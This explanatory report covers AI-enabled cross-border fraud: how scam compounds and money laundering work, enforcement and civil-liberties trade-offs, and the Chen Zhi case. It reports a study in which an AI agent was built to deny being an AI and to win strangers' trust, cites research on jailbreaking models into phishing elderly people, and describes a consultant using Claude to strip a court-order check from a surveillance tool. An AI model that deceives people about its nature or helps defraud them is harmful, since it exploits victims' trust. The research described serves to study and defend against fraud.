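# Cross-border enforcement against AI-enabled fraud and its civil liberties costs

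## How cross-border online fraud works and how states can reach it

Online fraud, or scamming, means deceiving people over the internet or by phone to take their money. Much of it crosses borders, with the fraudster in one country, the victim in another, and the money passing through several more. In recent years organised crime groups have turned it into an industry with its own buildings, managers and suppliers. Fraudsters now use artificial intelligence for tasks such as writing messages, translating them or faking a voice, and fraud that uses it is called AI-enabled fraud.

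Governments have fought the online fraud industry with measures ranging from routine extradition requests to air strikes. Several of the powers they use also affect people who have defrauded nobody, including journalists, government critics, ordinary users of blocked apps, and workers trafficked by the gangs. This is the main harm enforcement does to civil liberties, and its extent depends a good deal on who can authorise a power and who can review its use afterwards.

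### One scam, from first message to laundered money

Daren Li laundered money for a group that ran cryptocurrency investment scams on Americans, and his guilty plea allowed prosecutors to publish how the scheme worked. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty to Laundering Millions in Proceeds* (2024), Li is a citizen of China and of St Kitts and Nevis who lived in China, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. The group worked from scam centres in Cambodia. A scam centre is any site where a group runs online fraud as organised work.

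The scam began with an unsolicited social media message or phone call. The scammer then steered the victim to a website that resembled a real trading platform, according to a report on the plea deal in the financial newspaper Investment Executive. Other groups attract victims with online advertisements. The Sawyers, a couple in Melbourne, lost more than $2.5 million after clicking on one. Kim Sawyer told UN News (2026) that the scammer had a British accent and "used all the right financial market terms".

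The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes what usually happens next. The scammer moves the conversation to a messaging app and often introduces the victim to a group of supposed investment experts. The victim sends cryptocurrency to the fake platform and sees fake profits there. The scammers may offer a loan so that the victim can put in more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, collect those too, and disappear. Some victims then hear from a firm that offers to recover their losses, which is a second scam.

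In Li's case the money went first to American shell companies, which exist mainly on paper but hold bank accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, accounts controlled by Li and his partners received at least $73.6 million, including at least $59.8 million from such companies. Banks are presumably less suspicious of a payment to an American company than of one to Phnom Penh. Li's group then had the money converted into Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and sent to its own digital wallets. In the last step, brokers who trade outside the exchanges usually return the money to ordinary banks, according to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a study of the industry by the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

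The victims and the shell companies were in the United States, the scam workers were in Cambodia, the launderer, Li, had homes in three countries, and the cryptocurrency wallets had no fixed location. No police force could see or act on more than part of this. A California court sentenced Li to the maximum of 20 years in his absence, because he had cut off his ankle monitor and fled in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

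Prosecutors did better in a similar case. Jingliang Su, a Chinese national, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for his part in laundering $36.9 million from 174 Americans, an average of about $212,000 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Role in Crypto Scam Targeting Americans*. Again the scam centres were in Cambodia and the convicted man was a launderer. Launderers are probably easier to prosecute because they need American banks and companies, which puts them within reach of American courts, while the people who write the messages can stay in the scam centres.

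### Scam centres and forced labour

Scam centres take many forms. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a survey for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes flats and villas that a crew can abandon quickly, offices that pass for ordinary call centres, and Colombian prisons where inmates run scams. The most extreme form is the scam compound of Southeast Asia, a large guarded site whose operators control the workforce completely.

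OHCHR interviewed 19 people who had been inside scam compounds between 2021 and 2025 and reviewed statements from several dozen more. Some described sites of over 500 acres, with armed guards, walls topped with barbed wire, supermarkets and casinos. Most workers had answered a deceptive job offer. Operators took their passports on arrival and only then produced a contract; one Bangladeshi man had to sign for 18 months and promise $200,000 in profit. People who missed their targets faced beatings, hours of immersion in water, or sale to a harsher compound. Operators also demanded ransoms from families, sometimes while torturing the captive on a video call. OHCHR puts the workforce in the region at 300,000 or more, from 66 countries. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish what share of these workers are captives, and some people go in knowing that the work is fraud. But OHCHR cites independent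 investigations that confirmed most of the people released had been trafficked.

Under the non-punishment principle, which the Southeast Asian states have written into their regional trafficking treaty, a state should not punish trafficked people for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. But released workers told OHCHR of arrest, immigration detention, fines for overstaying and entry bans. Civil society groups in Thailand had helped about 34 people whom the authorities detained on criminal charges after they left scam centres, and in July 2025 a court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of them. Raids and mass deportations therefore fall on a workforce made up largely of crime victims.

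Compounds of this size also need protection from officials. Former workers described police officers who came into the compounds and took payments, and operators who knew of raids in advance. OHCHR quotes the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) as saying that large centres "could not exist without some official complicity". Amerhauser and Goodwin similarly conclude that centres thrive where protection goes beyond petty bribery and involves senior politicians. This is a serious problem for foreign police, who need help from governments that may include the people protecting the suspects.

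About three quarters of known compounds are still in the Mekong region, mainly in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, but operators tend to relocate when compounds are closed. *The Accountability Gap* (Pytlak, Weatherby and Scoggin, 2026), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts roughly 200 closures by early 2026 and describes operators who responded by looking for easier jurisdictions. East Africa, Sri Lanka and Timor-Leste are among the newer sites. OHCHR adds the Gulf states, West Africa and the Americas. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, reports growth in scam centres worldwide, and UNODC describes Asian-led centres in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific (Scoop, *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*). Operators can relocate cheaply because they need little beyond workers and an internet connection.

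### How much victims lose

The most solid loss figures come from complaints. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, which reported losses of $20.9 billion. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that, and cryptocurrency investment fraud alone for $7.2 billion. Victims fill in a form, and analysts may then assign a crime type, adjust the loss and remove duplicates where they can. The total is only a rough guide to what Americans lose to foreign scammers, because it includes about $1.6 billion from complainants outside the United States, as well as frauds that never crossed a border.

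The reported figure is almost certainly too low. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being scammed. The FBI was looking for people still in the middle of a scam, so that share would be lower among all victims. But people who have not noticed a fraud do not report it, and Pytlak and colleagues point out that others notice but keep quiet out of shame.

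Broader estimates exist, but they are much less certain. UNODC estimated in July 2026 that victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), which gives the total in Singapore dollars, reports that this is at least triple the 2023 level. However, the earlier estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion (UNODC, 2024) covered only East and Southeast Asia, so part of the apparent growth may come from counting more countries.

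Estimates of worldwide fraud losses differ by more than a factor of two. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reports that INTERPOL cites an estimate of $442 billion for 2025 and warns that under-reporting makes losses hard to measure. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite more than $1 trillion for 2024. Different methods are a much more likely explanation for the gap than a fall of more than half in 2025, a year when the FBI's total rose by 26%. Losses are probably very large and growing, but any global total seems unreliable.

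### Why police cannot simply act abroad

International law treats making a law and enforcing it as two separate powers. A state may make it a crime to defraud its residents from abroad, and its courts may try suspects who come before them. But its officers may not arrest, search or seize anything on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this core rule of territorial jurisdiction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. INTERPOL passes information between police forces but cannot arrest anyone, so it does not get round the rule. Several states may also have a claim to the same case. According to Greig (2026), in *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns*, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in September 2026 under which they will discuss which country should bring each scam case.

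The classic way to obtain a suspect is extradition, the formal handover of a person by one state to another at its request. The details vary, but the usual steps are these:

1. The requesting state sends the charges and a summary of the facts, or in some systems actual evidence, normally under a treaty.
2. Police in the requested state arrest the person.
3. A judge checks the person's identity, the treaty's conditions and any bar to extradition, such as a political motive behind the charge.
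4. A minister usually makes the final decision, and the person can often appeal against both the judge's ruling and the minister's.
5. After the handover, the requesting state may try the person only for the offences in its request, a limit that lawyers call the rule of specialty.

Judges deciding an extradition request check for dual criminality, among other conditions, meaning that the act must be a crime in both states. This is seldom an obstacle in fraud cases, because practically every country punishes fraud. The rule matters most when a government wants a critic returned. If the charge is insulting the president, a country with no such offence will refuse. A vague charge of "cyber fraud" against the same critic would pass this check, and the outcome would then depend on how closely the judge looks at the facts.

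Deportation can also send a person to another country, but it is a different procedure from extradition. It removes a foreigner under immigration law, and the only question is whether the person may stay. Officials need no foreign request, evidence of a crime abroad or dual criminality, and the rule of specialty does not protect the person afterwards. Courts usually review deportations less closely, and sometimes too late to prevent removal. A government can properly deport a scam worker whose visa has expired, but deporting someone precisely because another state wants to prosecute them is a problem, which lawyers call disguised extradition.

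States request evidence through a separate channel, mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to collect it, often under a court order in the receiving state. Critics have long called this process too slow for cybercrime. Pytlak and colleagues note that many platforms and email providers keep detailed logs only briefly. Scammers also favour temporary websites and disappearing messages, so the evidence may be gone before the request arrives. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, provides a common procedure for its 81 parties. A protocol that would let investigators request evidence directly from foreign service providers had three parties in April 2026 and needs five to take effect.

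Non-refoulement, the ban on sending a person to a country where they face a real risk of torture or similar serious harm, limits both extradition and deportation. It appears in Article 3 of the UN Convention against Torture and has no exception for people accused of serious crimes. Requesting states often promise decent treatment to satisfy it, and courts differ on how much weight to give such promises. The ban also matters for released scam workers. OHCHR found few routes to protection for those who were afraid to go home.

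### The routes states have taken

With cooperation this slow, and sometimes in the hands of corrupt officials, states have tried other ways as well.

- China has obtained suspects from other countries by extradition and by deportation, among them Chen Zhi, head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom the United States had indicted.
- Thailand has bombed scam compounds in Cambodia.
- The United States has combined prosecutions and sanctions with forfeiture, the permanent taking of property linked to crime by court order.
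- Singapore, Australia and the European Union have placed duties on online platforms.
- Russia, Taiwan and India have restricted apps and cited fraud as a reason.
- Nigeria, Pakistan and Cambodia have passed cybercrime laws whose offences also cover speech.
- UN member states have adopted a Convention against Cybercrime, not yet in force by mid-2026, and may add a protocol with further offences.

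### The human rights test

Most of these measures restrict somebody's rights, which is often lawful. States may never restrict freedom from torture, but they may restrict freedom of expression, privacy and freedom of movement. The main treaty on those three rights is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Under the covenant, as courts and UN bodies have interpreted it, a restriction has to pass four tests.

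A government that blocks a messaging app because scammers use it needs a *legal basis*, meaning a published law clear enough that people can foresee its effects and officials cannot apply it as they please. The block must have a *legitimate aim*, and protecting people from theft plainly is one. It must be *necessary*, so it fails if it would barely hinder scammers or if a milder step, such as removing their accounts, would be enough. It must also be *proportionate*, meaning that the harm to the millions who use the app to talk to their families must not outweigh the fraud the block prevents.

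The second test filters out almost nothing in this field, because fraud is a real harm that any government can cite, including one that mainly wants to silence people. Protection therefore depends on the other three tests, which need an independent court or regulator to apply them, and in many countries such oversight is weak. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, and Pytlak and colleagues report that in many countries people regard human rights law as a Western construct.

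Pytlak and colleagues also warn that cybercrime laws have often restricted content in ways that suppress dissent. Thailand's 2007 Computer Crime Act, for instance, dealt with hacking, phishing and computer fraud, but Thailand amended it in 2017 to cover fake news.

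## What AI has changed about online fraud

A scam centre could once target only as many victims as its staff could write to, in languages the staff knew. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have loosened both limits. The best evidence from inside the industry is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders. Most were low-level scam workers, usually trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

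The study examines romance-baiting, an investment scam that begins with weeks of friendship or romance by text. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. The sample was not random, because the researchers found interviewees through charities and field contacts, but such a uniform result leaves little doubt that the practice is common.

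### What AI does at each stage

The work starts with finding targets. Workers open social media accounts with bought identities, send "wrong number" messages in bulk and use the first few conversations to learn a person's job, family and investment experience. Team leaders then decide whether the person is worth more time. AI plays a fairly small part at this stage, though some compounds use it to vary the opening message. In a separate case, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, described a criminal who used its model to analyse data stolen by malware and profile the victims.

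Scam workers now routinely use AI for translation. They paste a rough draft into ChatGPT and ask for a version in Arabic, Spanish or Italian, or for a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. Their managers tell them to avoid Chinese models because they fear surveillance by the Chinese government. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a similar use by fake recruiters, working mainly in Eastern Europe, who had Claude rewrite clumsy English to sound like a native speaker's.

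For longer conversations, workers paste the victim's messages into an AI model and ask for a reply. Some compounds are testing having one worker run several chats at once, and a few groups have automated part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia and aimed at young Indonesian men, that combined typed prompts with an automated chatbot.

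The largest automated case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and charged users for messages through in-app coins. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 169,000 a day. Sending that many by hand would take about 230 people, each writing one message a minute for a 12-hour shift every day.

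Faces and voices are harder to fake for long. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers routinely use face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls. The FBI describes calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025. The dating-app studio did not trust AI with live video and hired gig workers to make the calls and follow users back on social media, with about one real person for every three AI personas.

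AI has probably changed fake websites least, because they were already cheap. A Chinese trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading site, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the shopping platform Taobao. AI does help scammers make supporting material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to make forged passports, legal notices and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen.

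Gangs still use people for the last stage. Once a victim trusts the scammer, senior staff take over and press for money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this work was too important to automate.

The laboratories' reports are limited because each company sees only the use of its own models. The companies also pick striking cases, and Anthropic says its cases are not typical. Still, the reports are consistent with the interviews on the main point. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups OpenAI banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The figure is based on OpenAI's internal signals, and the company has an interest in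 a favorable result.

### What the experiments found

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win a stranger's trust better than a person could. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, built to write short messages with typos, wait before answering, start conversations itself and deny being an AI. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scam techniques. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

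Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. The AI persuaded ten of them (46%) to install its app, and the human persuaded four (18%). Participants also gave the AI a higher overall trust score. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

The trust result seems more reliable than the app result, which rests on a difference of only six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also beginners, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending a stranger your savings. On the other hand, most of the volunteers had degrees and were probably harder to fool than many victims, and far stronger models have since replaced the ones in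 the trial. AI can probably build trust about as well as a trained novice, and perhaps better.

Two studies of phishing, meaning messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up information, are less informative about AI's advantage. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. No one received human-written emails for comparison, so the study shows that AI-written phishing works on some people, but not whether it works better than human-written phishing. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

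*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails that a model personalised using public social media data with phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. A different group of people rated each set. Readers found the AI emails more realistic and less suspicious, and the more personal an email seemed, the less it worried them. However, the group that read the AI emails knew slightly less about phishing beforehand, and the study measured opinions rather than whether people clicked.

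### The losses that victims link to AI

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to include figures for AI-related complaints, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses.

| Type of complaint | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share |
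|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks a company for a payment. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if the information in it refers to AI, so the 1% share depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. This helps explain why the share is so low for a scam that well-written AI emails should help.

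The 7% figure must leave out many investment losses that involved AI. Victims cannot see that AI translated a message, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. If ChatGPT is used daily across the compounds, as the insiders reported, the true share is far higher.

The label can also overstate AI's role. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" would presumably mention AI, even if a person had typed every message. Others may wrongly suspect a deepfake. Even a correct label shows only that AI was involved, and the victim might have lost the same money to a human scammer.

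The size of the losses also does not settle how much AI has changed fraud. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints gives about $145,000 for each AI-related investment complaint, against $118,500 for investment complaints overall. For romance fraud, the average is about $30,000 for AI-related complaints, against $40,000 overall. The $893 million is best read as the losses that victims suspected involved AI, not as a minimum or maximum for the damage AI does.

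### What cheaper conversation is worth to a scammer

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has tried to measure how AI affects scammers' income. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, it found that scam operations linked to AI tools took in $4,838 a day through 35.1 transfers, or about $138 per transfer. Other operations took in $518 a day through 3.89 transfers, or about $133 per transfer. The AI-linked operations therefore took in more because they received about nine times as many payments, each of nearly the same size.

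If a scam conversation costs a gang $5 in labour and a payment brings in about $133, the gang breaks even if about one conversation in 27 leads to a payment. If AI lets the same staff hold nine times as many conversations, each costs about 56 cents, and the gang breaks even at about one payment in 240 conversations. The $5 is an assumption, but the break-even rate falls to a ninth whatever the starting cost is. The other inputs come from Chainalysis.

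According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers now drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts, because they aren't worth weeks of a worker's time. AI can carry on these conversations with little labor, which removes much of the reason to drop such people and so affects who becomes a victim. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* similarly reports that staffing used to limit how many people a network could target at once, and that AI tools removed that limit.

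The ninefold gap almost certainly overstates the effect of AI itself. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified AI use by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Larger and better organised gangs are more likely to buy such tools, and they would earn more than other scammers even without them. However, a gang that paid for ChatGPT with an ordinary card would be counted in the comparison group, which would make the gap look smaller. Chainalysis has shown that successful operations buy AI tools, but how much of their success comes from the tools is still unknown.

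### Would automation push states towards controls on everyone?

If AI can do the talking, it may also change which enforcement powers work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Language models can do most of the work that scam workers now do.
2. Gangs will therefore need fewer workers and fewer compounds.
3. Raids and extraditions, which reach people and buildings, will then achieve less.
4. States will turn to controls on communications, identity and payments, which affect everybody who uses them.

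There is good evidence that much of the work in online scams is scripted and done almost wholly by text. In one scam company of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff did this kind of work, sending opening messages and building trust. If models did all of it, about 40 people would remain, few enough to fit in a large villa.

It is much less clear that the compounds are emptying. Insiders told the same researchers that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model, and none reported a fully automated scam. The Poipet network that OpenAI banned in 2026 was using ChatGPT to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs, with flights and meals included, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. Since it was still recruiting, the network was probably not replacing its workers with AI. AI may even make captive workers more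 valuable, because each one can now bring in more money.

But the insiders' remark about cost dates from 2024 and 2025, and the price of using models has been falling. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to speed up the change, since a gang that loses its buildings has more reason to automate. The result might look like the dating-app studio, whose human helpers were gig workers paid per message and per call. Anthropic's account gives no sign of a guarded site. The shift is plausible and has at least one working example, but in late 2026 most of the evidence still shows AI being used alongside forced labour.

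If scams do become automated, raids would be much less useful, and operators already escape them by relocating. Extradition would hold up better, because an automated scam still needs a boss and launderers like Daren Li and Jingliang Su to open bank accounts and move the money. Gangs would also have less reason to traffic people, which would be a large gain.

Researchers' current recommendations lend some support to the last claim, that states will turn to general controls. Heiding and Lermen propose digital identity systems, possibly optional, that let recipients check who sent a message, and laws requiring anyone who registers a website address to prove their identity. They also suggest legally requiring AI companies to watch for misuse.

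Gressel and colleagues make the proposal with the widest reach, that software has to follow whole conversations and look for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. They based this on a test of three standard content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, none of which the filters correctly identified. One filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but for the wrong reasons; it classified a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment.

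Scanning private messages for romance scams would be a serious intrusion. Scammers move victims to encrypted apps early on, so the software would have to work inside those apps or on people's phones. It would also have to read the messages of people who are actually in love, some of whom will also discuss money. Identity checks on website owners would similarly expose a dissident who needs to publish anonymously. But neither proposal comes from a government, and neither depends on AI having replaced scam workers, since both would work equally well against messages typed by captive workers. A state that wants such powers can already use ordinary fraud to justify them.

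Anthropic has used narrower measures. It banned the dating-app studio's accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. It also asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of abuse, so most users don't have to provide it. These measures can be evaded, since the studio had reached Claude through resellers who rotated accounts, but a proportionality test would favour trying them first.

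The same Anthropic report describes a case that shows the risk of the broader kind of control. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards and can match people against the national biometric register. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check removed from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number. The platform had nothing to do with fraud, but general anti-fraud controls would collect the same kinds of phone and identity records. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the platform still works because it runs on local models.

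## Chen Zhi, indicted in the United States and handed to China

Even if AI takes over much of the chatting, someone still owns the scam operation and collects its profits. The most prominent person accused of this so far is Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. American prosecutors published an indictment against him in October 2025. Three months later Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China, where most of the case against him remains out of public view.

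### The Prince Group and the allegations

Chen, a 38-year-old born in China, built the Prince Group into one of Cambodia's largest companies, with interests in property, banking and tourism. He also advised Prime Minister Hun Manet and Hun Manet's father and predecessor, Hun Sen, according to Sasipornkarn (2026) in *Cambodia*.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), prosecutors describe these businesses as cover for one of Asia's largest criminal organisations. They allege that the group built and ran at least ten forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia, and that Chen kept records on each of them, including a ledger listing the type of fraud each team in a compound was running. In 2022 an associate allegedly boasted that the group had earned more than $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and related crimes. The boast is weak evidence of the amount, and the losses prosecutors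 itemise are far smaller. A network in Brooklyn allegedly passed on more than $18 million from over 250 American victims between May 2021 and August 2022.

Prosecutors also accuse Chen of violence and bribery. When an associate discussed beating a man who had "caused trouble" at a compound, Chen allegedly approved but said not to beat him to death. Executives allegedly paid officials for warnings of raids. According to the indictment, the group sought protection from officials in China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and its Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service.

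The indictment does not mention AI. The closest thing it describes is a pair of "phone farms", where 1,250 mobile phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts.

Chen denies all the charges. His lawyers call many of the allegations "provably and obviously false", according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). A spokesperson for Chen and the Prince Group called them "simply a distraction" from the question of how the United States obtained the bitcoin it is now trying to keep.

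### Sanctions, arrest and handover

A Brooklyn grand jury approved the indictment on 8 October 2025. The court kept it secret at first, which normally gives police a chance to arrest a suspect before he learns of the charges. Within a week prosecutors unsealed it without an arrest. They also filed a claim to the bitcoin, and the United States and Britain announced sanctions. Reuters' *Cambodia arrests, extradites alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China* (2026) reports that the American sanctions covered 146 targets and the British sanctions covered six people and six entities. Officials can impose sanctions without a trial, and those affected can challenge them only afterwards.

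The United States may have lost its best chance to arrest Chen by making the case public in October 2025. He had visited the country in April 2023 on a diplomatic passport, which a foreign official allegedly helped him get after receiving luxury watches. He had also lived in Singapore and Britain, which both have extradition treaties with the United States. Once the case was public, he had strong reason to avoid all three countries.

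According to Bahgat (2026), in *Cambodia extradites suspected crypto scam boss to China*, the Cambodian government at first said that it did not protect criminals but accused neither Chen nor his company of anything. In December it revoked his Cambodian citizenship. On 6 January 2026 it sent him to China with two other men, Xu Ji Liang and Shao Ji Hui. Two days later Cambodia's central bank ordered the liquidation of Prince Bank, so the case also affected ordinary customers.

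The interior ministry said it had acted at China's request after a joint investigation of several months. It described all three men as Chinese nationals and gave no details of the alleged crimes. Its statement, as Reuters quoted it, referred to "cooperation in combatting transnational crime" and named no treaty or court. Revoking Chen's citizenship mattered because many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens or do so only under strict conditions. Cambodia's power to revoke citizenship also worries government critics, who could lose theirs without having committed any fraud.

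Cambodia repeated the procedure on 1 April 2026 with Li Xiong, whose citizenship it had also revoked. Li is a former chairman of Huione Group, a financial business. Chinese state television linked Huione to the Prince Group and called Li "a core member of Chen Zhi's criminal gang". Sasipornkarn's report describes Li both as "deported" at China's request and as "extradited". If it was a deportation, it looks like disguised extradition.

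In June, Cambodia extradited Liu Ren to China. Chinese police accuse Liu of founding a group that ran online gambling platforms aimed at Chinese citizens, according to *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026).

### Why China got him

Cambodia signed an extradition treaty with China in 1999 and has none with the United States. That made a Chinese request easier to grant, but it can't fully explain why Cambodia handed Chen to China, because a state can hand over a foreigner without a treaty.

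China also had a genuine claim to try Chen. The best evidence is in the American indictment, where prosecutors reproduced a ledger listing 16 teams in one compound. Five are labelled Chinese, four European and American, four Vietnamese, two Taiwanese and one Russian. The ledger does not give each team's takings, so it cannot show which country's victims lost most. But if it is genuine, teams in the compound were cheating Chinese people as well as Americans.

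Cambodia's leaders probably had their own reasons for sending Chen to China. A public trial in Brooklyn would have examined who protected the compounds, and Chen might have testified against officials in return for a shorter sentence. A Chinese court is much less likely to publish evidence that embarrasses a friendly government. Hun Manet told the news agency AFP in February that his government "did not know that he was the kingpin" and rejected claims of collusion.

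It is not known how hard China pushed Cambodia to hand Chen over. The public record contains a request and a joint investigation but no threat, though China may not have needed one because it is Cambodia's largest foreign investor. Britain had also frozen Chen's British assets, and Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong had opened investigations. The most likely explanation seems to be that sending him to China relieved some of this pressure without giving American prosecutors a potential witness. Chen lost his Cambodian citizenship in December, which suggests that Cambodia had planned the handover for at least some weeks.

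China may also have had something to hide. Prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that an official of the Ministry of Public Security offered to get Prince Group associates "off the hook", and that one of Chen's associates offered to look after the official's son in return. The police now investigating Chen answer to the same ministry.

The United States is unlikely to get Chen from China, because the two countries have no extradition treaty and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. A spokesperson for the Justice Department's National Security Division nevertheless described the bitcoin seizure and China's actions as a "successful disruption of a criminal organization", according to Bloomberg Government.

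### The case in each country

Most of what is known about the Chinese case comes from the business magazine Caixin. Its article *押解回国半年后 跨境赌诈犯罪集团头目陈志被批捕* (2026) reports that Chen was formally arrested on 6 July and lists the offences he is suspected of. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) explains the possible penalty.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
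| Offences | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud; conspiracy to launder money | Suspected fraud, running casinos, illegal business operations, copyright infringement and intentional injury |
| What is public | A 25-page indictment with dates, sums and excerpts from messages | Mainly the list of suspected offences |
| Stage | Indicted in his absence | Formally arrested |
| Heaviest possible penalty | 20 years in prison on each count | Death |

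The July list of accusations adds intentional injury and copyright infringement and drops concealing criminal proceeds. It may change again. Intentional injury can carry the death penalty if it caused death, or caused severe injury by especially cruel means. Formal arrest in China comes before an indictment. It means that prosecutors have agreed to let the police keep holding the suspect during the investigation. Some English-language headlines wrongly called the accusations charges.

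The delay is also unusual. Chinese police can normally hold a suspect for at most 37 days before prosecutors decide on formal arrest, but Chen waited six months for that decision. Six months is the limit for residential surveillance, which can amount to detention outside the ordinary jails. Police may have used it here, but nobody has confirmed this.

Some of Chen's alleged associates remain outside both cases. In June 2026 Singapore's police were investigating two of them for money laundering, according to AsiaOne's *2 Chinese associates of alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi being investigated* (2026). The American indictment refers to seven unnamed co-conspirators, one of whom allegedly handled the group's dealings with the Chinese police. 凤凰网's *太子集团又一“幕后大佬”找到了* (2026) reports that journalists believe they have identified this man, but the United States had neither charged nor sanctioned him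 by August 2026.

### The fight over the bitcoin

American prosecutors cannot try Chen while China holds him, but they can still pursue the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), filed in a Brooklyn court, seeks about 127,271 bitcoin as the proceeds of fraud or property involved in laundering. A civil forfeiture case like this one is against the property itself, so it requires no conviction. The government has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

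The United States already held the coins when it filed the claim. They were worth around $15 billion in October 2025 and roughly $9 billion by March 2026. At the price of about $61,750 per coin that CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026) showed in late November, they were worth about $7.9 billion.

The U.S. Attorney's Office in Brooklyn declined to say how the United States obtained the bitcoin. Prosecutors say Chen laundered scam profits partly through LuBian, a bitcoin mining business with sites in China and Iran, and that by about 2020 he personally held the keys to the wallets. In December 2020 somebody emptied LuBian's wallets of coins then worth about $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Government reports that the coins moved to new wallets in June 2024, after sitting untouched until then, and that the holder was unknown until the American announcement. James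 McGovern, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg that the office's secrecy made sense because disclosure could compromise future investigations.

In November 2025, a Chinese state cybersecurity agency said the 2020 theft was probably a "state-level hacker operation" led by the United States. The long wait fits a government better than an ordinary thief, who would usually want to sell, but it would also fit a thief who was afraid of being traced. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, said it was unclear whether the coins had moved through a hack, an inside theft or a government operation.

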